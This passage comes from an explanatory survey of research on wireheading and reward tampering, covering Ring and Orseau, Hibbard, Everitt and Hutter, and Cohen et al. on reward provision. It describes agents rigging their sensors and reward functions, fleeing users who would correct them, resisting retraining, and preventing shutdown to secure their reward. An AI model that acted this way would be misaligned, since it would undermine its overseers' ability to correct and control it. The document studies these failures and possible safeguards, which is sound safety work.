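Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not complete proofs. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for a general AI, but such an agent would not care about delivering parcels. In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) tested approximations of several ideal agents in small grid worlds. Two kinds of knowledge-seeking agent that sought unpredictable observations became "hooked on noise" and stopped exploring. A third kind, which sought observations that would change its beliefs, explored normally.

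Once a reward-seeking agent uses the box to keep every reward at the maximum, it can lose utility only if something changes its program, so it still has a reason to act. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to keep its own code intact.

### AIXI in grid worlds

Aslanides also gave an approximation of AIXI a chance to take over its own reward. The agent searched a maze for a tile that dispensed rewards. The maze also contained a blue tile that would alter the agent's senses so that it always received the maximum reward. The agent planned six steps ahead and searched normally until the blue tile came within that range. It then went straight to the blue tile and did nothing useful afterwards.

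Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, extended this experiment to agents that could change several of their own parts. The blue tile replaced the reward signal in one version and the reward function in another. In two more versions, it replaced either the agent's observations or the function that produced them, so that every place looked as if it contained a reward dispenser. The agents used all four kinds of tile. They sometimes failed to do so because of their limited computing power, but they used the tiles consistently when the researchers let them plan far enough ahead.

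These results confirm what the reward maximiser's formula implies. They provide little evidence about how an agent would discover such an opportunity, because the agents knew the map from the start, except for the dispenser's position. Aslanides's agent headed for the blue tile before ever stepping on it, so its model must already have included the tile's effect. The incentive was also extreme, because once the tile replaced the reward signal, each step gave a reward of about 10¹⁶, far more than the agent could get from the dispenser.

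### Utility over inferred states

The goal-seeking agent is the most troubling of Ring and Orseau's four for Dewey's proposal, because it has a fixed utility function and receives no reward. But its utility depends only on its observations, whereas Dewey's U also depends on the agent's actions. Dewey's U could therefore assign zero utility to a parcel that the robot "saw" after covering its camera.

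Alex Mennen objected in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) that a utility function over whole histories still depends only on what the agent can see, not on what is happening outside it. This is true, but people also have only their own experience to go on, and they can usually tell a film from a real event. However, designers cannot list in advance every action that might falsify an observation, so the agent has to identify those actions itself.

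Hibbard proposed a way to do so. The agent first finds the program q that best explains its history, allowing for how plausible the program was to begin with:

q₀ = argmax_q P(h | q) ρ(q)

Here ρ(q) is the program's prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. The agent then uses q₀ to infer what hidden states z the world has probably been in, and applies its utility function to them:

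u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) u₀(h, z)

Hibbard compares this with caring about his dogs. When he cannot see or hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content because of that belief rather than anything he can see. A film on television affects his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the dogs.

In one of his two worked examples, the agent can directly observe a switch that is either on or off. The switch keeps its position for four steps and then moves to a random one. The agent gets 1 point whenever it correctly guesses the next position. If it watches the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and right half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps using a delusion box, it cannot see the switch and its average falls to 0.5, so it does not use the box.

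The agent knows that the box only hides the switch because it tried the box during an earlier learning period. Whenever it turned the box off after a step or two, its observation returned to its earlier value, so something outside the agent must have stored that value. If the box had been on from the first step, the agent would have lacked this evidence and might have believed the false observations. An agent that has seen its sensors both working and blocked is therefore harder to fool.

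The agent avoids the box only because it needs to see the switch to guess well. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would not need to keep looking. It would then have no particular reason to avoid the box, although using the box would do no harm as long as the model stayed accurate.

Inaccurate models can cause simpler failures. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard imagines mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and trying to dry his hair with it. The designer also has to write the utility function before the agent has learned the model it refers to. A designer who wants "John Smith" to be healthy has to describe him well enough for the agent to identify the right person in that model. If nothing in the model matches the description, the agent either fails or keeps looking.

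Even a utility function about the state of the world may not be enough, because the box is part of the world. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) give the example of a utility function equal to whatever number the agent's altered sensor reports, which would lead the agent to rig the sensor. They prove that an agent has no reason to use the box for its own sake if its utility depends only on the "inner state", meaning everything except the box's setting.

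Majha and colleagues raise a further problem for agents that run on real computers. A cleaning robot might get reward for believing that a room is tidy. If it stores this belief in memory, it could edit the memory or replace the procedure that updates it. It has a motive to do so if it evaluates plans by predicting the reward it will get from its future beliefs. If it instead uses its present model to predict how tidy the room will be, it would expect the edit to leave the room dirty.

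### Learning what a goal refers to

A designer who can't write down a utility function might teach it by example. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski considers a system that learns to build bridges this way. If the system learns to classify camera images, it can satisfy its classifier by playing a video of a bridge in front of the camera. Designers could label some such tricks as failures, but they couldn't anticipate them all, especially if the system keeps getting smarter while its classifier stays the same.

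The system could instead apply the classifier to states of its world model, as in Hibbard's proposal. It should then reject the video for the right reason, since its world model contains no new bridge. If the system later adopts a different theory of physics, designers can retrain the classifier on the original examples.

But people had to label those examples. The system might conclude that "bridge" means "something people labelled as a bridge in these training examples", which always fits the labels at least as well as the intended meaning. Suppose engineers label 1,000 warehouse scenes and get three wrong. The rule "a parcel reached the bay" fits 997 of the labels, and the rule "the engineers labelled this as a delivery" fits all 1,000. More examples cannot rule out the second rule, because it fits any label the engineers give.

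Demski suggests asking people to classify imaginary scenes in worlds where nobody is labelling anything. A bridge in such a world would count as a bridge under the intended rule but not under the rule about labels. The system would have to describe these worlds in terms people understand, which Demski regards as a large problem in itself.

He calls the incentive to hack a separate reward system the "easy problem of wireheading", because observation-utility agents avoid it. The hard problem arises when the utility function refers to something the agent can manipulate, such as how much a person likes its plan. An approval-directed agent tries to avoid this by choosing each action according to how much people would approve of it, without planning ahead to get more approval later. It still needs a trustworthy model of what people approve of, and it may do worse than agents that plan.

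### Value reinforcement learning

It is much easier to reward an agent than to write down a utility function for a goal such as making people happy. Everitt and Hutter tried to keep this advantage with "value reinforcement learning", in which the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, much as de Font-Reaulx's agent treats it as evidence about basic value. A judge who knows the true function u\* looks at the state s and issues a reward of u\*(s). The agent receives

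r = d(u\*(s))

where d describes any change that it has made to its sensor. It then rules out every candidate function u for which u(s) ≠ r.

This form of learning does not prevent wireheading by itself. Every remaining candidate utility function assigns the state a value of exactly r, so the agent's estimate of its utility always equals the reward it observed. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent makes the same choices as a reward maximiser.

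They illustrate the problem with a chess-playing agent that considers two utility functions. One has a probability of 2/3 and gives −1 for losing. The other has a probability of 1/3 and gives +1 for losing. Both give 0 for a neutral position. By the agent's initial beliefs, losing is worth

2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3

so it should prefer the neutral position. But suppose it can also fix its sensor to report a reward of 1. If it loses and sees a 1, only the second function survives, and by that function losing is worth 1. The agent therefore plans to lose and rig the sensor.

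Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may take. For every state that an action might lead to, the agent compares two probabilities. B(r | s) is the probability that it will see reward r in state s, and C(r | s) is the probability that the state deserves r, according to its current beliefs about the utility function. It may take the action only if they are equal for every possible reward:

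B(r | s) = C(r | s)

With the rigged sensor, the chess agent is certain to see a 1 after losing but thinks there is only a 1/3 chance that losing deserves it, so it may not take this action. Under the restriction, no action can be expected to shift the agent's beliefs in a particular direction, though the reward it then sees can still teach it something. The value of an action is now

V(a) = Σₛ Σᵤ B(s | a) C(u) u(s)

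where B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s. The neutral position is worth 0 and losing is worth −1/3, so the agent chooses the neutral position.

The designers don't have to list the ways an agent could tamper with its sensor. In a simulation with 20 states and rewards from −3 to 3, a reward maximiser always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported 3. Under most settings, all the actions permitted to the restricted agent left its sensor accurate.

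However, the result covers only a single action followed by a single reward. The designers must also ensure that the two probabilities agree whenever the sensor is accurate, so they need some states in which they know the sensor is accurate. Two such states were enough in the simulation. Finally, the agent must not give much initial weight to the hypothesis that utility is whatever the sensor reports, because no evidence could count against that hypothesis, as with Demski's rule about labels.

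### AIXI with other utility functions

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with a much wider class of utility functions over histories. One reason is that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they gave it.

The new utility function must be "continuous", which roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference. Otherwise, there may be no best plan. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once and gets a utility of 1 − 1/t for pressing it at step t. It should press the button eventually, but it always does better by waiting one more step.

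Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance, so the probabilities of AIXI's next observations can add up to less than 1. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter argue that we could equally interpret it as ignorance about what happens next.

The choice can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action always pays 1. A risky action pays 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the agent receives anything. Rewards at step t count for 2^(−t). Always choosing the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If the end means death, always choosing the risky action is worth

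2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

Suppose the agent treats the end as a gap in its knowledge and assumes the worst possible continuation. The smallest reward in this example is 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step. The risky policy is then worth 4/3, and the agent prefers it. If the smallest possible reward were 0, the two interpretations would give the same values.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for any continuous utility function, but this does not solve the delusion box problem. A function that counts the parcels the robot sees can be continuous, and the best policy for it may be to cover the camera with a picture of parcels. The designer still has to find a function that tracks the parcels themselves.

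### From ideal agents to trained networks

All these agents choose actions by calculating with a utility function, or a set of candidate functions, that someone has specified. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the network it produces works this way, and the network might not maximise any simple function of its history or of the state of the world.

The theory therefore applies to a trained network only to the extent that it plans in one of these ways. If the network predicts its own reward and chooses the plan with the highest total, we should expect it to use a delusion box that it understands. If it judges plans by how many parcels its model predicts will reach the bay, it has no reason to use the box. A network that reacts without planning would not seek out the box unless training had already strengthened the actions that lead to it.

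Dewey's argument about rewriting U is also weaker during training. An observation-utility agent keeps its U because it decides whether to change it. The training algorithm, however, updates a network's parameters after each episode whether or not the network's current goals would favour the change. To resist, the network would have to understand the training process well enough to influence the updates through its behaviour.

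## Whether the agent models reward as the score or as the signal

Everitt and Hutter's agent started with a list of candidate utility functions and a rule for choosing between them. An agent in the real world may have to learn what its rewards depend on. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that this uncertainty could lead a very capable agent to take control of its own reward.

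### A box, a camera and a card

The argument starts with a thought experiment that sets aside the problem of badly chosen rewards. A magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and a program passes it to an agent as its reward. The agent plans ahead to get as much reward as possible. The designers want the agent to raise the number on the box, whereas in MoneyWorld pursuing the displayed number meant neglecting the task.

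The agent has to work out what its actions must change to earn reward, and two explanations fit its experience:

- **The box hypothesis:** reward equals the number on the box.
- **The signal hypothesis:** reward equals the number the camera sees.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, both hypotheses predict every reward equally well. Under Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other, so even a million matching rewards do not change the odds.

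The agent could test the two hypotheses by holding a card with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the card, because the designers connected the reward to the camera. The agent will then reject the box hypothesis and maximise what the camera sees. No experiment could favour the box hypothesis over the camera hypothesis, since the box affects the reward only through the camera. Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute" the idea that the signal itself was the goal.

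### When the test is worth running

Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.6 per step by improving the world. Preparing and using the card takes ten steps, during which it earns almost nothing, so the test costs about 6. If the signal hypothesis is true, the agent can then show the camera a 1 for the remaining 990 steps and gain 0.4 on each, or 396 in all. If p is its probability for the signal hypothesis, the test changes its expected reward by

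396p − 6

Suppose the prior odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the box, so the signal hypothesis has probability p = 0.05. The test is then worth 13.8, although the agent thinks it will probably fail. If the card shows 1 and the reward is 1, this was nearly certain under the signal hypothesis. Under the box hypothesis, the box would have had to jump to 1 at that moment, and we can assign that a probability of 1 in 1,000. The odds for the box fall from 19 to 0.019, and the agent becomes 98% sure of the signal hypothesis.

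The value of the test depends heavily on how much time the agent has left to use the answer.

| Steps left | Gain if the signal hypothesis is true | The test pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | Never pays |
| 100 | 36 | 1 in 6 |
| 1,000 | 396 | 1 in 66 |
| 100,000 | 39,996 | 1 in 6,666 |

Cohen made the same point in words in a forum comment the year after the paper. Even if an agent finds the intended reading of its rewards quite a bit more plausible, wireheading would be worth trying "just in case" if the agent has a long horizon and would lose little by testing it.

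### The six assumptions

Cohen goes through the assumptions in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The first is that the agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. He imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess early what earns reward in each game, test its guesses and use what it learns. The example is convincing for guesses such as "collect the coins", but an agent can test those without thinking about the computer that delivers its reward. Gwern's slot-machine network adapted to new payouts without needing a theory of where they came from. The assumption is more plausible for a system that already knows about cameras, computers and graders.

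The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes recognizing when information is worth gathering. The CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level without checking whether its reward had come from the coin. Cohen expects such premature certainty to make agents less capable, and so expects better training to remove it. He also suspects that agents in such experiments could not have checked, because they no longer saw their reward. But many deployed systems don't see their reward either. A language model that gets no reward while it works would learn nothing about reward from holding up a card, so the argument applies best to agents that keep receiving rewards and can observe them.

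The argument depends most on the assumption that the agent does not start out heavily biased towards the box hypothesis. Cohen thinks this assumption fails for a chess program, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a theory in which the program runs on a computer on Earth and gets its reward when that computer records a win. AIXI's rule halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its description. If the signal hypothesis takes 20 more bits, its prior odds are about one in a million, and the agent in the example would need nearly 16 million steps ahead of it for the test to be worthwhile. An agent that has to understand computers and cameras for its work already has most of the parts of the signal hypothesis, so it may need only a few more bits to describe it.

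One of the interviewers suggested training the agent out of the signal hypothesis. People could hold cards in front of the camera themselves and press a button to indicate that those rewards don't count. Cohen answered that the agent could then adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, that reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. Extra examples likewise fail to rule out Demski's rule about labels. Cohen thought that enough exceptions might make the signal hypothesis too complicated for the agent to adopt, and he wanted people to look into it. The exceptions would have to be of different kinds, since pressing the same button a thousand times doesn't make the hypothesis any longer.

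Next, the test must sacrifice little reward. Cohen considers this very likely, because a brilliant agent can usually think of such an experiment. But if people are watching, the agent risks more than the ten steps it loses to the test. In the example with 1,000 steps and p = 0.05, the agent expects 613.8 from testing and 600 from carrying on as before. A 2.3% risk that someone sees the card and shuts the agent down for good would make testing the worse choice. The agent may not have to run the test at all, though. If a smudge on the lens once turns a 3 into an 8, the reward will match the 8, and the agent will learn the answer without a test.

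The last two assumptions are that the agent has some way to secure control of its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat the people trying to stop it. The argument needs both to conclude that tampering with the reward would lead to catastrophe. An agent that only held the card up to the camera, or edited the memory cell that stores its reward, would collect a 1 until someone switched it off. To keep collecting it, the agent would have to prevent anyone from switching it off. In an article that The Decoder republished, Cohen and Hutter add that the agent could always use more energy to protect the camera against asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans", and so would compete with us for all of it. Cohen doubts that other AI systems could guard against this, because if they also wanted their rewards secured, the more advanced agent could offer to do that for them, and they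 would have no reason to refuse.

Both assumptions depend on what the agent can do and on who is guarding it. The condition that the agent be "sufficiently advanced" also makes the argument hard to test. Cohen expects an agent that cannot take over to avoid doing anything that looks bad, since that would only get it shut down. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) concludes that testing is unlikely to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable long-term planners, and that governments should not permit developers to build them. If so, good behaviour in a test is weak evidence that an agent is safe, but it can't count in favour of the theory either. The early steps of the argument are easier to check. Researchers could give a language model a running reward, a visible box and a harmless way to cover the camera in a simulated room, then see whether it tries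 the cover once and how it acts on the result.

### Agents that would ignore the card

The argument is about agents that plan to maximise reward as they model it. Turner holds that training doesn't usually produce such agents. If he is right, the conclusion doesn't apply to most trained networks. Cohen thinks this is partly a dispute about words. He says that a chess program is convinced reward comes from winning, where someone else would say that it just wants to win. He prefers his wording because it emphasises how strong the program's bias must be.

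However, this wording doesn't distinguish what an agent believes from what it wants. Just as people can refuse a drug they know would be rewarding, our warehouse robot could be sure that its reward comes down the wire and still go on delivering parcels. This robot would learn from the card how its training works, but not what to aim for. The assumption about bias rules out such a robot only if we read the assumption as a claim about what the agent wants, which is the point in dispute.

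Cohen's main reply is that no system will become far better than people at maximising reward without trying to. That seems right for rewards that can only be had by manipulating the signal, but under normal conditions a robot that is extremely good at delivering parcels also gets extremely high reward, whether or not it is trying to. Cohen also responds to the comparison with evolution, which left people with goals other than fitness. Evolution can only select among people who have actually lived, so it has had little time to adapt us to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy in simulated situations and correct it before they arise. This would remove some mistaken goals, but only if the simulated situations include chances to tamper and the algorithm scores the results by the signal.

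The abstract of the 2022 paper describes a broader class of agents, whose observations inform them about their goal. For these agents the card test works less well than it first appears. Suppose the agent treats reward as evidence of what its designers want, as in de Font-Reaulx's account. A 1 that it wrote on the card itself then tells it nothing, like the robot's +1 from the battery, so the odds stay at 19 to 1. If the box drops to 0 when the agent stops working, giving up work for the card is worth only 0.05 per step by its own lights, compared with 0.6 for working. But it could do both. Working with the card in place is worth

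0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62

So even this agent has a slight reason to interfere with its reward, provided that the card doesn't hinder its work or deprive it of useful feedback. But it has no reason to neglect the rest of the world to focus on the camera. The version of the argument that ends in disaster requires an agent that treats the reward it receives as authoritative, even when it has produced that reward itself.

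*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) restates the conclusion that self-preservation combined with reward tampering, if feasible, is the best strategy for maximising reward. This is plausible as a claim about optimal strategies, but it leaves open whether a given system is looking for one.

### Ways to break an assumption

A better reward would not help the agent with the camera, because the box is already right. Cohen therefore dislikes the term "specification gaming", which suggests that more careful designers could have avoided the problem. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) similarly argues that better-specified rewards can close loopholes in a task, but that preventing wireheading requires systems that cannot gain control of their own reward signal. Cohen and colleagues discuss five approaches that might make one of their assumptions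 fail, and their concerns about each.

**Myopia** means caring only about the next reward or the next few. With 25 steps left, the agent in the example never has reason to run the test. Cohen is fairly comfortable with a horizon of an hour, but warns that the period must be too short for the agent to stop the clock that ends it. He has also proposed sealing the agent in a room with the person who rewards it and ending the episode before the door opens. The agent can learn from every earlier episode without caring about reward in later ones. It might still deceive the person in the room, and everyone else benefits only from what that person understands and carries out. MONA, a more recent form of myopia, adds human approval of each step. David Lindner, who works on MONA, told the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025) that preparations for tampering tend to look very odd for the task, so people would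 not approve them and training would not reinforce them.

**Risk aversion** changes how the agent handles uncertainty. Cohen's pessimistic agent judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible hypothesis predicts. In the example, the agent never tests because in the worst case, where the box hypothesis is true, testing would leave it with 594 instead of 600. When every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act in its place. It is unclear how far such an agent would go beyond what its mentor has shown it.

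**Imitation** uses no reward, and Cohen would like developers to train with it alone. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of one. They also consider whether a planning process inside the imitator might seek power in order to predict better, and answer with the same appeal to simplicity as in the chess case. Such a process has only ever affected the computation that leads up to the next prediction, so a theory in which its choices affect the Earth would be more complicated than necessary. These arguments apply to pure imitators, but developers now usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning.

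**Quantilization** is a compromise between the two. The system imitates only the best-scoring fraction q of what a person might do, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under plain imitation. If q is one in ten, an action with a probability of one in a million rises to at most one in 100,000. If q is one in a trillion, the same action could be the only thing the system does. A well-calibrated imitator has to give small probabilities to many actions that no person would take, because it cannot rule them out, and a quantilizer with a very small q would choose from these actions. Cohen suggests an imitator that leaves such probability unassigned and requests another demonstration.

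Developers often penalise a language model during training for moving too far, as measured by KL divergence, from a "base policy" that has only learned to predict text. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show a related weakness in this method in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*. The penalty no longer reliably controls an advanced agent when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do.

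In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers a goal from human behaviour and then pursues it. Cohen argues that this brings back the original ambiguity, because the agent sees human actions only after a machine has recorded them. The agent could infer that people acted to achieve good results, or that they acted to make the machine record human-looking actions. An agent that settled on the second explanation would take over the machine and feed it such recordings, but Cohen thinks the agent is somewhat more likely here to dismiss that explanation from the start.

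## Tampering with the reward function and its inputs

The agent with the card falsifies what a camera sees. An agent could also rewrite the program that turns the camera's reading into reward, or mislead the people who decide what the program should reward. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter published *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* in 2019 and revised it with two colleagues in 2021. The paper examines when a reward maximiser has a reason to tamper in any of these ways and how designers could change its goal to remove that reason.

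### Reading incentives from a diagram

The analysis uses causal influence diagrams, in which squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent the quantities it maximises and circles represent other relevant variables. An arrow means that one item can affect another, except that an arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

Suppose our warehouse robot maximises the signal on the wire. A small diagram of its situation has two routes from its decision to its reward:

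robot's action → parcels in the bay → reward

robot's action → reward program → reward

An agent can have a reason to change something only if it lies on a route from the agent's actions to its reward. The parcels and the program are both on such a route. The wall screen is not, because the robot can change it with the keypad but no arrow leads from the screen to the reward. If the robot uses the screen to spot jammed parcels, a route runs from the screen to the reward, but it passes through one of the robot's own later decisions. Then the robot's only reason to affect the screen is to make it more informative. It might wipe off dust, but it would gain nothing by typing in a false count.

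A diagram can show that an agent has no reason to tamper, but it cannot prove that the agent has one, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. A diagram also assumes a particular goal for the agent. Like the theorems about AIXI, the results describe agents that maximise a stated quantity and do not show whether training produces such agents.

Everitt and Hutter distinguish three kinds of tampering by what the agent interferes with:

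- **The reward function:** the robot edits the program so that it accepts empty boxes.
- **The feedback that trains the reward function:** the robot asks the staff leading questions, and their answers teach the program to accept empty boxes.
- **The inputs to the reward function:** the robot tapes a picture of a parcel in front of the sensor.

Specification gaming, by contrast, does not alter the reward process. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets because this earned more points than finishing the race.

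### Rocks and diamonds

In Everitt and Hutter's running example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Two squares of the grid hold the parameters of its reward function. At each step, the agent receives

R = θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds but not rocks, so θ_d starts at +1 and θ_r at −1. Stepping on a parameter's square switches that parameter between +1 and −1.

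Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks, and the goal area has room for all three. With the original parameters, the agent can earn at most 1 per step, by bringing in only the diamond. If it first steps on the rock square, θ_r becomes +1, and bringing in everything earns 1 + 2 = 3 per step. The user would value this result at 1 − 2 = −1. A standard agent maximises the total reward it will receive, so it changes the parameter if enough steps remain to make the detour worthwhile, even though the reward function was correct at the start.

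In the 2021 revision, the parameters start out reversed, rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. A user in the grid corrects both parameters when the agent passes. The agent should let the user do this and then collect diamonds. A standard agent instead sets both parameters to +1 and collects everything.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, while designing agents that could rewrite their own code. At step t, a standard agent maximises

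Σₖ R(Sₖ; Θₖ)

where Sₖ is the state of the grid at a future step k and Θₖ stands for the parameters at that step. Schmidhuber's agent judges every future state by the parameters it has now:

Σₖ R(Sₖ; Θₜ)

In the 2019 gridworld, stepping on the rock square changes Θₖ but not Θₜ. Under Θₜ, a goal area containing all the objects still scores −1, so the agent fetches the diamond instead of changing the parameters.

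This agent must be able to apply its reward function to imagined situations. A learned prediction of reward is not a safe substitute, because a few accidental steps on the rock square would train the predictor to assign high reward to tampering.

The agent's plans also depend on what it expects to do after its reward function changes. One version foresees that it will pursue the new goal. The other plans as if its current goal will guide all its later actions, which may be false. The table shows what each version does in the 2021 grid, again with one diamond and two rocks.

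| Agent | What it does | Reward it receives per step | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both parameters to +1 and brings in everything | 3 | −1 |
| Present reward function, foresees changes | Avoids the user and brings in the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Present reward function, ignores changes | Passes the user and brings in the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that foresees changes never touches the parameters, yet it serves the user even worse than the standard agent. It avoids the user because a correction would make it collect diamonds later, which its current reward function penalises. Like Dewey's agent, it protects its goal whether or not the goal is right, which helps against accidents and sabotage but also makes it resist correction. In another variant, an expert and a fool chase the agent to give it feedback, and it runs from both. Once one of them catches it and changes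 its goal, it runs only from the other.

The agent that ignores changes has no reason to avoid the user or to seek the user out. It gets the right result in this grid because the user is on its route. It would also cross a parameter square on its shortest route and accidentally reverse its own goal. Everitt and Hutter imagine giving it a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. Even if the agent knows that the user wants only a million diamonds and will later try to change its goal, it starts the process because its current reward function values every diamond.

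The learning algorithm may influence which version we get. SARSA updates its estimate for an action using the next action the agent actually takes, so the estimate can reflect a later change in behaviour. Q-learning uses the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. The 2021 revision cites analyses suggesting that some forms of SARSA naturally account for such changes and that Q-learning naturally does not.

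The results for both versions assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the reward function, for instance, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

### Learning what the user wants

When feedback trains the reward function, an agent can gain reward by choosing whom to ask for feedback. In a worked example from Everitt and Hutter, the user wants diamonds and an expert has just told the agent so. The agent has two actions left. It succeeds 25% of the time when it tries to gather a diamond and always when it tries to gather a rock. It can also ask a fool, who always answers "rocks". It earns a reward of 1 each time it gathers what the latest answer named.

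Trying for diamonds twice is worth 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Asking the fool and then gathering a rock is worth 1, so a standard agent asks the fool. An agent that judges both plans by the feedback it already has values the second plan at 0 and tries for diamonds.

Another solution is to make the user's actual wishes θ the agent's goal and treat feedback only as evidence about them, much as de Font-Reaulx's agent treats reward as evidence of basic value. On average, no plan can then shift the agent's beliefs in a chosen direction:

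E[P(θ | feedback) | plan] = P(θ)

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the user wants rocks. If it asks the expert, its probability is equally likely to become 100% or 0%, so the average is still 50%. It already knows what the fool will say, so asking the fool leaves its probability at 50%. The agent therefore has a reason to ask the expert but not the fool. It also has a reason to keep its line to the expert working and to avoid irreversible steps while it is still learning.

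However, the designers have to tell the agent how reliable each source is, because it never observes the user's true wishes and so can't work this out from feedback. If the designers describe the fool as at least as reliable as the expert, the agent may ask both and average their answers. It may also ignore a genuine correction that it wrongly considers uninformative, or interrogate the user by force to learn more.

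A "counterfactual" agent needs less information about its sources. It works out what feedback it would have received under a fixed, safe policy and pursues the goal that feedback implies. If the safe policy visits only the half of the grid where the expert is, the fool's answers never count. But the agent needs a good model of what would have happened, and it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Both kinds of learning can require a lot of computation. The 2021 revision suggests making these agents ignore changes to their own learning process, so that the user can replace the process if it goes wrong.

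### Rewarding beliefs instead of images

In a third grid, the agent and its reward function share a camera that shows only four squares. One place on the grid adds a fake diamond to the camera's view, as if the agent had taped a photograph to the lens. A standard agent covers the whole view with fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area. Sharing the camera provides some protection, because the agent can no longer see where it is going. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent can cover that camera's view with fake diamonds and still see.

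To solve this, Everitt and Hutter adopt Hibbard's proposal to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. The agent knows that the photographs are not diamonds, so it gets no reward for them. Like the cleaning robot that could edit its memory, it must judge plans by its current beliefs rather than its future ones.

The 2021 revision adds that the reward function must be able to interpret the agent's beliefs even as learning changes how the agent represents them. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a diamond is in the goal area. Its world model might record this belief as (0.9, 0.1) now and as (0.1, 0.9) after further training. A reward function written for the first format would then encourage the agent to keep diamonds out. An agent that foresaw this might resist further training of its world model. An agent that ignored such changes would not, but someone would have to update the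 reward function whenever the format changed.

### When any reward may be false

These designs assume that something in the system is trustworthy, such as the present reward function or the designers' description of the expert. A more general model comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). Each state s has a true reward Ṙ(s), and a corruption function C turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

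R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then always shows the maximum.

An agent's regret is the amount of true reward it loses compared with an agent that knew everything from the start. If every true reward function and every form of corruption is possible, then every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. If the robot distrusts the reward from the shower and bakes cakes instead, the reward for cakes could equally be the false one, and the robot can't determine from its observations which one is false.

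Everitt and colleagues prove that a reward maximiser can lose nearly all the available reward even in some environments where only a few states can be corrupt, high true rewards are common and the agent can reach any state. An agent that uses the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward can also lose nearly all of it. If it cannot find out which states are corrupt, it ends up preferring a particular observed reward, which may come from a corrupt state. De Font-Reaulx's agent could therefore wirehead by mistake.

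The solution is to let the agent check a state's reward from another state, which Everitt and colleagues call "decoupled" feedback. Suppose at most one of two rooms has a faulty sensor, and the robot reads a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. The true rewards could both be 0 if the shower sensor is faulty, or both be 1 if the kitchen sensor is. Now suppose the robot can also read each room's reward from the other room, and the two readings for each room match. Matching readings could be wrong only if both sensors were faulty, so the robot can trust them.

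In general, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent must be able to check each reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states, most of which will be right because at most q of them can be corrupt. A supervisor's evaluations back in the lab could meet this condition, but an ordinary reward cannot, because the robot learns the reward for being in the shower only while it is there.

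Without such checks, an agent can reduce the risk by choosing at random among all the states with high observed rewards, a form of quantilisation. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid where the goal squares were worth 0.9 and one corrupt square showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. A Q-learning agent averaged an observed reward of 0.924 and a true reward of 0.009. One of the randomising agents averaged an observed reward of 0.915 and a true reward of 0.765, although its true reward varied widely between runs. Each visit to the corrupt square raised the Q-learning agent's estimate of the value of going there, so it kept returning without needing any concept of reward.

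### Rewards stored in movable blocks

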